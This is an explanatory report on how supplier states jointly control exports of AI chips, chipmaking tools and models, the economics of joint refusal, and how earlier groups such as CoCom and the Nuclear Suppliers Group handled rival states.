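# Joint control of advanced AI by supplier states, and whether rival states can take part

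## What are supplier controls on AI, and at what levels do states cooperate?

Supplier controls on AI are rules that governments use to decide who abroad may have the chips, chipmaking machines and leading models that their companies produce. A supplier state is one whose firms make an input to advanced AI that others cannot easily replace. Among the few such states, the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan account for most of the supply chain, and Germany and Japan provide parts and materials that the others rely on. Taiwan is counted here because it licenses its own exports, although most governments do not recognise it as a state. These governments increasingly coordinate their decisions, usually with China in mind.

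Some supplier states also talk to China about the risks of AI. They can do this while keeping their controls, because "cooperation on AI" can range from a joint statement about a danger to a joint decision on which buyers to refuse.

### From chip design to customer

The supply chain for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, starts with chip design. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which specialised chips do in parallel far faster than ordinary processors can. The research group Epoch AI estimates, using data to the end of 2025, that chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's in-house designs make up much of the rest. China's main designer is Huawei. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's chips are less certain because it has no revenue model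 for them, and it warns against taking its ranges too literally.

Nvidia's chips are made by other companies, which need lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company in the world that sells machines that use it. ASML's web page *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML", and Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026) reports the same. ASML depends on two German firms, the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, which gives Germany some leverage over the supply of these machines too. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, this dependence is one reason ASML can raise output only gradually.

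China is trying to build its own lithography machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put its output at five older deep-ultraviolet machines a year, compared with 130 machines from ASML. A Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototype exists but had produced no chips by August 2026. In October China was advertising a breakthrough, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that ASML was still far ahead. China's weakness is specific to lithography. In etching and deposition, the steps that remove material from a wafer and add it, James found that Chinese toolmakers were outselling the American firm KLA, though KLA's main business is inspection equipment.

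An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and the American firm Micron's at 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from this memory in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. The change would hardly matter for export policy, since both companies are South Korean. China's CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint Research's high-bandwidth figures, but its share of ordinary memory rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

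The processor itself is made in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives Taiwan's TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including chips for televisions and laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. TrendForce reports that AI processors kept TSMC's most advanced established production lines fully booked, while SMIC's growth came from consumer electronics and the supporting chips used alongside AI processors.

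The finished chips go by the thousand into data centres, and a few American companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, so China's real access is larger. Epoch AI doubts that enough chips are smuggled to narrow the gap much, which would take millions.

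Training happens in these data centres, often on rented machines. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon, all of them American firms. Frontier developers were not using most of the world's AI computing power as of May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A rule about chips therefore applies to many buyers who will never train a frontier model.

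The customer is at the end of the chain. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally keeps the trained model on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to it, so it can check who they are, limit what they do and cut them off. Structured access is a stricter form of this, in which approved users run a model under set conditions without receiving a copy. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot recall them later. Whether states can license models as they license chips is therefore a separate problem.

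*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each dual-use good on the group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that their refusal stops the buyer. EUV lithography is the clearest example, and high-bandwidth memory is also a good one. Chip design fits this definition less well, since Google, Amazon and Huawei all have working alternatives to Nvidia. With so few suppliers, only a few governments would have to agree on controls, but they may not want to lose the sales, and outsiders may backfill, meaning they sell buyers replacements for what the others withhold.

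### Export controls, licences and the number of states involved

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. To apply for a licence, an exporter names the product, the buyer and the intended use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A control need not be a ban, but it becomes one in practice for a destination if the government refuses every application to export there.

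American rules define advanced AI chips by performance, so a chip above the threshold needs a licence whatever its maker calls it (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari gives three reasons why governments control hardware: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and officials can measure computing power in a way they cannot measure an idea or a dataset.

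A licence controls the sale of chips, but the buyer may later use them for another purpose or ship them on through a third country. A company that cannot buy them may rent the same computing power from a cloud provider. Ansari observes that export controls depend on somebody being able to detect all this but provide no means of doing so. Detecting it requires verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it keeps an agreement.

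Each government generally licenses exports from its own territory. The Dutch government decides on ASML's machines and the South Korean government on memory chips from Korean factories, although American authorities also claim authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. No single government controls every step of the supply chain, so suppliers look for partners. Their cooperation can be bilateral, between two states; plurilateral, among a limited group of states; or universal, open to all states, as the United Nations is. Some writers use "minilateral" to mean much the same thing as "plurilateral". Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses it for narrow, selective groups of like-minded nations, which it contrasts with bodies that have universal membership.

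Members of a plurilateral arrangement are often like-minded, but they do not have to be. China, for example, was one of the 28 countries that attended the AI Safety Summit Britain hosted in 2023. A supplier group is a plurilateral arrangement whose members agree on what to withhold, from whom, and on what conditions.

### Three levels of cooperation

Suppose a company in one supplier state trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. This is a dangerous capability, meaning an ability of an AI system that could cause mass harm. Another example is the ability to help make biological weapons. Other governments would want to know about the model, and what they learn depends on the level at which they cooperate.

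General safety dialogue is the most open level of cooperation. It covers AI risks, principles, incidents and testing methods that states can discuss without sharing sensitive technical details. At this level, the company's government states that the risk exists, but nobody names the flawed software. Delegates might agree that developers should test for such abilities before release, and that governments should warn one another when an AI-assisted attack spreads across borders. A participant acting in bad faith would learn little that it could not read in the press, though it might win credit for promises it does not intend to keep.

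In restricted work, participants share the details of dangerous capabilities only with vetted people or governments. These details include which programs had flaws, how often the model succeeded, what tools and instructions the testers gave it, and which safeguards failed. A partner needs this information to repeat the test or repair its own systems, but an attacker could use it to exploit flaws that nobody has fixed. Testers may also need the model itself. Belfield expected that independent tests by government AI safety institutes would require structured access and perhaps even the trained parameters. Ansari notes that Britain's institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and that no law obliges the developers to take part.

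At the third level, joint supply controls, governments decide together who may have the system or the chips to build another like it. They might agree that only approved security teams can use the flaw-finding model, or that none of them will license advanced chips to a particular buyer. This requires less technical detail about the model than a joint test does, but it commits each government to turning away customers. A dishonest member can quietly sell what the others hold back. It can also study the shared lists to learn which goods its partners consider irreplaceable and which front companies they have spotted.

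| Level | What participants share | What a dishonest participant could gain | Who usually takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety dialogue | Statements of risk, principles, incident reports, general testing methods | Prestige, and some idea of what worries the others | A wide range of states, rivals included |
| Restricted work | Test results, unfixed flaws, details of failed safeguards, sometimes access to the model | Working means of attack, and ways to get past tests and safeguards | Developers, government testing institutes and trusted partner governments |
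| Joint supply controls | Lists of goods and buyers, licensing decisions, intelligence on smuggling | Sales that others gave up, restricted goods, knowledge of gaps in enforcement | Supplier states, mostly American allies and partners |

The levels classify what governments exchange, regardless of what the meeting is called. One summit can include a public session on risks and a closed session on test results. The border between the first two levels also shifts, because "testing methods" can mean a principle, such as testing before release, or a detailed procedure for getting a model to produce an attack, which belongs in restricted work. States don't have to go through the levels in order. Two governments can hold a useful general dialogue for years while refusing to sell each other any advanced chips.

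Groups of states tend to be smaller when betrayal by a member would do more harm. The Carnegie Endowment paper treats this as an advantage of having many institutions instead of one, because governments can vary the membership according to the issue, the participants' skills and the politics between them. The international network of AI safety institutes is an example. Belfield's 2024 list of its members includes ten countries and the European Union's AI Office but not China, although Belfield adds that China had committed to founding its own institute.

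A state can take part in supply controls in two ways. It can be a member that helps decide whom the group refuses to supply, or a buyer that accepts conditions, such as inspections, in return for supply. A government that would never admit its rival as a member might still consider selling to it on such conditions.

### Who counts as a strategic rival

A strategic rival is a state that another treats as a long-term military and technological competitor. In Washington the term usually means China, and in Beijing it means the United States. The Carnegie Endowment paper calls the two "strategic adversaries" and warns that such states are especially prone to setting up competing institutions. Other supplier states need not share Washington's view in full. A Dutch or South Korean official can see China as both a security concern and a customer that domestic companies do not want to lose.

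A state's place in the supply chain also does not determine whether it is a rival. China buys foreign chips, competes with the firms that make them and, through Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, is becoming an alternative supplier of some of the same goods. Russia has no leading firm at any step between chip design and customer, but it is a strategic rival of the United States and has mattered more than China in the older supplier groups for nuclear and military technology.

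## When does joint refusal by suppliers work?

A refusal hurts a buyer only if the buyer cannot get the same thing elsewhere. Its effect therefore depends largely on whether the suppliers sell substitutes, which can replace one another (as Canadian wheat can replace American wheat), or complements, which are useful only together (like the lens and laser of a lithography machine).

### Substitutes and complements

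Suppose a buyer needs 100 chips a year and gets 50, 30 and 20 of them from three suppliers. The two larger suppliers refuse to sell. The third can raise its output by half, so it delivers 30, and the buyer is 70 short. The 10 extra chips are called backfill. If the third supplier has time to build factories, it might deliver all 100, and the other two would have lost their sales without reducing the buyer's supply.

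Now suppose the three suppliers make different parts of one machine. If any of them refuses, the buyer cannot build the machine, even if it can buy the other parts.

A group selling goods that buyers can easily replace therefore needs most of the market. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) cites a result from trade theory that, for such goods, only a country with more than half of the productive capacity can change the terms on which others trade. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger) finds that a dominant state's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of an input. A buyer that is 20 chips short can drop its least valuable uses, but losing its last 20 would stop its most valuable ones. For the same reason, even a modest outside source restores much of a buyer's safety.

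The value of the trade is a poor guide to whether joint refusal will work. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) points out that a small trade flow can matter greatly if it contains a certified component with no near-term substitute.

Chipmaking tools include both kinds of good. A Chinese factory with excellent home-made etching tools still needs lithography machines, and ASML ships 90% of the immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation below EUV, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The United States had its own chokepoints, and its 2022 rules covered eleven types of equipment for which American technology had no foreign substitute, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Where foreign substitutes existed, toolmakers in third countries used the American controls to win Chinese customers, according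 to CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. A buyer can also turn an older product into a partial substitute. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* reports that Chinese firms print finer patterns on older immersion machines by exposing the wafer several times.

When suppliers sell complements, one refusal is enough, so each supplier would prefer that another give up the sales. Economists call a collective benefit "best-shot" when it depends only on the largest contribution and "weakest-link" when it depends on the smallest. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) introduced the distinction. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the most free riding in laboratory games in the best-shot case and the least in the weakest-link case. Refusal with substitutes looks like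 a weakest-link problem, since one willing seller with spare capacity can undo it. But the low free riding found in the laboratory probably doesn't carry over, because a supplier that keeps selling also picks up the customers the others turned away.

### Why each supplier sells

Suppose two states make substitute products, and both states would be safer if a rival had neither product. The payoffs here are invented and combine sales with the value each government puts on its security. If both sell, each gets 10. If both refuse, each gets 15, because the added security is worth more to them than the lost sales. If only one sells, it gets 20 because it takes the other's customers, while the one that refuses gets 0 because it loses its sales without becoming safer.

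| One supplier's payoff (invented) | If the other refuses | If the other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 15 | 0 |
| Sell, with no penalty | 20 | 10 |
| Sell, with a penalty of 8 | 12 | 2 |

Without a penalty, each supplier does better by selling, whatever the other does. It gets 20 rather than 15 if the other refuses, and 10 rather than 0 if the other sells. Both therefore sell and get 10, although they could have got 15 each by both refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and Drezner uses it to explain why coalitions that impose sanctions break up.

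His example is the American grain embargo that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina pledged to limit their own sales. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew, followed by Australia and then Canada. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

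Suppose selling also carries a penalty of 8, such as lost access to an ally's market. A supplier that expects the other to refuse gets 15 by refusing and 12 by selling, so joint refusal holds. But a supplier that expects the other to sell gets 0 by refusing and 2 by selling, so joint selling holds too. Joint refusal therefore depends on whether the suppliers trust each other to refuse. If *p* is the chance that the other supplier refuses, refusing is worth 15*p* on average and selling is worth 10*p* + 2, so refusing is better only when *p* is above 40%. With a penalty below 5, joint refusal would not hold, and with one above 10, refusing would be better whatever the other supplier did.

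Consultation raises *p*. Governments that meet regularly can agree on a starting date, compare the licences they have refused, and explain a suspicious sale before a partner treats it as betrayal. Drezner argues that international organisations hold coalitions together mainly through this kind of reassurance, because threats to punish defectors are hard to believe when carrying them out would also hurt the punisher. He notes that statistical studies had found either no correlation or a negative one between how much countries cooperated and whether sanctions succeeded, which he attributes to coalitions that lacked the support of an international organisation. But most of those sanctions sought political concessions, and an export control can succeed without any if it keeps the goods from the buyer.

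Climate policy offers a more hopeful case for penalties. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models countries that agree to cut emissions and finds that, without sanctions on outsiders, only coalitions making minimal cuts are stable, but that small trade penalties can hold a large coalition together. In export controls, a US House committee advanced two bills in April 2026 that combine coordination with pressure. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to coordinate controls with allies. The MATCH Act would extend American controls to toolmakers in allied countries that had not aligned their rules within 240 days. Just Security supports both, but the Dutch cabinet objects to the MATCH Act as an infringement of sovereignty. If pressure of that kind makes governments less willing to consult, it could lower *p* while raising the penalty.

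The buyer can also change the payoffs, as the Soviet Union did with its offer to Argentina. Chinese regulations issued in April 2026 allow the government to forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign controls that it considers unjustified. If such retaliation reduced each refusing supplier's payoff by 4, joint refusal would be worth 11, while selling alone would be worth 12 even after the penalty of 8, so the penalty would no longer be enough to deter it.

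### Delay against replacement

The payoffs describe refusal as a single decision, but controls last for years, and the buyer uses those years to look for alternatives. Refusal also makes the alternatives more profitable. A domestic chipmaker that could not compete with Nvidia gains customers when Nvidia is no longer allowed to sell to them, and its government has a stronger reason to subsidise it.

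Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a buyer with free access to imports would need 12 years to build its own supply, and that a refusal shortens this to 8. The buyer goes without for 8 years, but the suppliers lose their leverage, and perhaps the market, 4 years earlier. If the buyer stockpiles two years' supply before the control takes effect, the shortage lasts only 6 years. Whether the refusal benefits the suppliers depends on how valuable a temporary lead is and what they do with it.

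Advocates of controls stress the delay. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that controls raise China's costs, stretch its timelines, and give the United States time to expand allied supply and put its own AI to use. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that cutting off American suppliers gives Chinese firms a stronger incentive to replace them and a larger market. Both can be right if the controls slow China at first and speed it up later. But CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that reducing dependence on foreign chip equipment was official Chinese policy before the American controls of April 2018, so ITIF's argument should be corrected to say that the controls only sped up that effort.

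In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari summarises, the best controls fall between very strict ones, which speed up the rival's own innovation, and very lenient ones, which allow persistent circumvention. The effect also depends on which goods the group withholds. Refusing to sell chips sends customers to the rival's own chipmakers, which find it harder to serve them if the group also withholds chipmaking tools. A group that withheld chips but kept selling the tools would give the rival both a reason to replace the group's chips and the means to do so.

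The buyer's economy matters at least as much. The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology but could not spread it through its industry, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), whereas Chinese firms are absorbing what they obtain and building on it. Estimates based on the Soviet case therefore probably overstate how long refusal would delay China.

Refusal can slow the suppliers down too. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, and firms with smaller markets tend to spend less on research. In 1960 the US government funded 65% of American research and development, so it could make up for the sales it forbade. By 2024 its share was 19%. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that companies now lobby so hard against controls that policy swings between strict and lax. That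 may be worse than a steady policy of either kind, because the buyer still has reason to build replacements, and it stocks up whenever the rules loosen. They propose tax credits for research in the affected industries, to give the companies less reason to resist.

### Small groups and the cost of consensus

Keeping a technology from a rival benefits every state that fears the rival, including those that gave up no sales. In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is so small that hardly anyone contributes voluntarily. In a small group, some members will contribute, but the total is too low and the largest member contributes more than its share. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed this for military spending. In its simplest example, Big Atlantis buys all the defence it wants, which is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself,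 so Little Atlantis buys none. NATO in 1964 roughly fitted the theory. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%, although Portugal, at 7.7%, did not fit. Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in the oil exporters' group OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts in output to keep prices high.

Small groups are also easier to watch. Six members have 15 relationships to manage, while 42 members have 861. Defecting from a large coalition also brings a larger gain, because more suppliers have given up customers the defector can sell to. But a small group works only if it includes every supplier who could replace the withheld goods. Belfield found that this is easier in the AI supply chain than for nuclear goods, which have many more makers. Just Security proposes six founding members for a group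 on chipmaking tools: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

If the group decides by consensus, every member has a veto. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed control, independently of the others. Six members would all agree 74% of the time, but 42 members would do so only 12% of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, and one determined opponent can matter more than the number of members. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member group for military and dual-use goods, requires consensus to update its control list, and Russia has vetoed updates since 2022.

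Delay weakens joint refusal even when there are very few suppliers. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached a deal on immersion lithography in 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to older machines until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime.

The consensus rule survives because each government enforces the controls through its own laws and customs officers, and a government that lost a vote would have little reason to enforce the result energetically. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates the problem of reaching an agreement from that of enforcing it. He argues that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that control lists tend to grow, which makes enforcement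 harder and encourages members to defect.

### Where the simple model misleads

Smuggling violates the assumption that governments decide what gets sold. Both governments may refuse to sell while companies and middlemen keep trading, and smugglers can charge more when the official refusal is more complete. According to one report that Drezner cites, more than a thousand loaded trucks a week still passed between Macedonia and Serbia after the United Nations imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia in 1992. A larger penalty on the Macedonian government would not have helped much if that government could not police its border. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) describes how legal trade may also get around sanctions, when goods redirected to countries outside them reach the target indirectly.

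The 15 for joint refusal is the most doubtful number in the table, because governments rarely know how much outside capacity exists or how quickly the buyer will adapt. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a target without knowing its exact level. The uncertainty did the most damage when other members could not make up for one person's low contribution. Suppliers of substitutes are in a similar position.

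Governments may also value joint refusal differently. A government that values joint refusal at 9 and sales by everybody at 10 isn't free riding when it sells, and reassurance that its partners will refuse won't change its mind. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a similar gap between the United States, which has more at stake than its partners in its security competition with China, and Europe and East Asia, which have more at stake in trade.

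Payments between suppliers can narrow the gap. The economist Julian Hinz and his co-authors simulated sanctions coalitions and found that joint action raises the target's costs and lowers the burden on each member. In a release from the science news service idw, Hinz suggests that transfers between members with low and high costs could make coalitions last longer. Suppose one government values joint refusal at 25 and its partner values it at 9. The partner would get 12 by selling alone, even after the penalty of 8, so it does better by selling. A payment of 4 for refusing would raise the partner's total from refusal to 13 and leave the payer with 21.

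## How did earlier supplier groups treat rivals?

The Soviet Union was the target of one Western-led supplier group while it was a founding member of another. From 1949 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep arms and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1975, while CoCom was still operating, Soviet officials met their American, British and French counterparts in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Those talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004 and to which Russia still belongs.

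### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members, 17 of them by 1993, kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the communist bloc had to ask the others. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) describes this as a veto by each ally over the others' exports, which is more power than members of the later groups have over one another. The veto directly addressed the temptation to sell when one's partners refuse, because no government could openly make such a sale without breaking the rules.

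Companies could still make forbidden sales secretly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, shipped computer-controlled milling machines to a Soviet shipyard, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could shape large propellers very precisely, which makes a submarine quieter and harder to find. The exporters had described them to the licensing authorities as simpler models that the rules allowed. The affair became public in 1987, and the US Congress barred imports from the companies responsible. How much the sale helped the Soviet navy is disputed, since its submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

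A veto over governments' decisions could not stop this kind of smuggling. The bloc also organised its own purchases. East Germany's secret trading enterprise, Kommerzielle Koordinierung, ran 180 front companies in the West and bought embargoed technology, among other things.

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its members had begun negotiating a successor the previous November, by which time governments had agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Soviet Union, which CoCom had been created to restrain, had already ceased to exist, so CoCom never had to decide whether to admit it.

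### The Soviet Union in the nuclear talks

Exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after existing conditions on nuclear exports failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Its other members agree not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civilian material does not go into weapons. A committee of exporters within the treaty had drawn up a "trigger list" of equipment that could be sold only under safeguards. But the list left out know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

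On 18 May 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards and for which the United States had provided heavy water. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger chose to hold a discreet meeting of the most advanced suppliers rather than a large public conference, according to papers in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

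Kissinger and his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter but could become one. It had also co-sponsored the NPT and followed the treaty's norms in its own nuclear dealings. The Americans worried mainly that Moscow might dislike being the only communist government in a group of American allies, and they planned to reassure it that Soviet allies could join later.

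France was much harder to recruit. By December 1974 the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend, but France had not answered and West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did. French officials feared that developing countries would see the group as a cartel of nuclear "haves", and told the British that they wanted to avoid a CoCom for nuclear technology. In April 1975 Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone, and meet informally and in confidence. The consensus rule, a concession to an ally, now gives Russia and China a veto in the nuclear group.

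Seven governments met in London that month. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* told Kissinger that the seven broadly agreed on four conditions. A buyer should promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them physically, and attach the same conditions if it sold them on. The governments differed considerably over enrichment and reprocessing, the two ways of making material for a bomb. Canada, Britain and the United States favoured "full-scope" safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France would accept safeguards only on what a supplier had sold. Under the French rule, a country could import an inspected reactor and build an uninspected weapons plant beside it. No other government would accept stricter terms than France did, so the guidelines of November 1975 left out full-scope safeguards.

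That dispute was among Western allies, and Soviet delegates generally favoured stricter rules. In 1976 they discussed with British officials how to strengthen controls, though they doubted that some American proposals were practical, according to a record in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023). The Soviet news agency TASS raised concerns about West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil and France's with South Africa, in a report summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023). Moscow had a commercial and political interest in criticising Western sales, but in 1977 it also joined Britain and West Germany in pressing for more meetings, which it did not need to do for propaganda.

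The Soviet Union's presence caused problems. American officials hesitated to invite Brazil, partly because they did not want the Soviet Union to learn of their talks with Brazil. The problem was more serious with Pakistan. As early as 1976 British officials suspected that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, devices that control the frequency of an electricity supply. Most inverters have ordinary uses, such as in lifts, but a high-frequency type can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1978 Britain asked other governments one by one to stop such sales. It did not approach Moscow, because officials feared that the Soviet Union would use the affair to draw Pakistan closer.

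By then the group had stopped holding full meetings. France feared the reaction of developing countries, and the Carter administration had turned to a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Fifteen governments, including the Soviet Union, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, had the IAEA publish the guidelines in February 1978. The full group did not meet again until March 1991.

### Rebuilding the group after Iraq

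Iraq had signed the NPT and still ran a secret weapons programme, largely by buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover. The discovery of the programme brought the suppliers back together. Moscow at first suggested including large customers such as India, but it agreed to resume without them. France had decided to join the NPT and so dropped its objection to full-scope safeguards. In 1992 the group made these safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, and it also adopted a control list for dual-use goods.

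Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides for itself whether to license its exporters' sales, but it notifies the others when it refuses a dual-use sale, and they consult it before approving the same one. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one supplier after another until one agrees. Before adding a dual-use item to the control list, the members consider whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be useful. They also consider how many suppliers exist and how much civilian trade the control would affect.

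China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five permitted nuclear powers, and its firms could supply complete reactors. Its entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 brought an important outside supplier under the group's guidelines, but not completely. China went on to build more reactors for Pakistan, which does not accept the full-scope safeguards the guidelines require, and argued that an agreement older than its membership covered them. The United States disagreed. Russia had tested the same rule in 1994, when its plans to supply India with enriched uranium and a power plant worried other members.

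### India as exception and applicant

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, later exempted India from its central rule. Since 1992, the group had barred most nuclear trade with states without nuclear weapons unless they accepted international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The rule applied to India because the NPT recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested before 1967. In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, members met in Vienna to consider the waiver.

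Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted to end trade if India tested again and to bar sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, and gave way after slight changes to the text and a statement from India reaffirming its moratorium on testing. One diplomat said afterwards that many delegations had felt pressured by the Americans.

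China took a less visible part. Pacific Forum (2019) cites reports that Chinese officials encouraged the Austrians and Irish to hold out, that President Bush spoke to President Hu Jintao, and that the Chinese delegation stayed away on the last day. Lewis (2008), an arms control specialist writing that month, also understood that overcoming Chinese opposition had required Bush's direct intervention. Neither account rests on published Chinese records. The official statement by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) lists China only as one of the governments that adopted the decision by consensus.

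The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to supply India's safeguarded civilian facilities and provides for them to consult one another if they think circumstances require it. Several governments declared that a new nuclear test would end the exemption, but the text does not say it would end automatically. Ending it would take a consensus, so a single government friendly to India could keep it in place.

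The same rule has worked against India since it applied for full membership in 2016. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that a new member needs everyone's agreement. China wants India to sign the NPT first, and ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports the American view that China's veto is the obstacle. A column in a Pakistani newspaper, The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, lists Switzerland and Austria among the other doubters. Critics suspect that China is protecting Pakistan, but several Western governments have also made China's formal argument. India was still collecting endorsements in 2026, when Slovakia offered its "constructive approach" during a visit by Prime Minister Modi, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*.

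The consensus rule therefore lets any member block changes to what the group last agreed. It preserved India's exemption and has kept India from becoming a member. A rival that joins can also block later applicants.

### Missiles: Russia in, China out

Seven Western governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and of parts for them. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the regime is informal and works by consensus, like the other groups.

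Russia joined the missile regime in 1995, after settling a dispute with Washington by agreeing to limit a sale of rocket engine technology to India. China promised in the early 1990s to follow the regime's main guidelines and applied to join in 2004. Members did not accept it, chiefly because the United States doubted that Beijing controlled its companies' missile-related exports. India joined in 2016, and China is still not a member. The nuclear group includes China but not India.

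China's failed application suggests that a supplier's importance is not enough to get it admitted. China was a large potential supplier of missile technology, which was a good reason to bring it under the rules, but existing members apparently gave more weight to the risk that it would ignore those rules.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over CoCom's work in 1996, names no target state. Members exchange information and agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use technology. Each government then makes its own licensing decisions and cannot veto another member's sales. Russia was a founding member, but China has never belonged.

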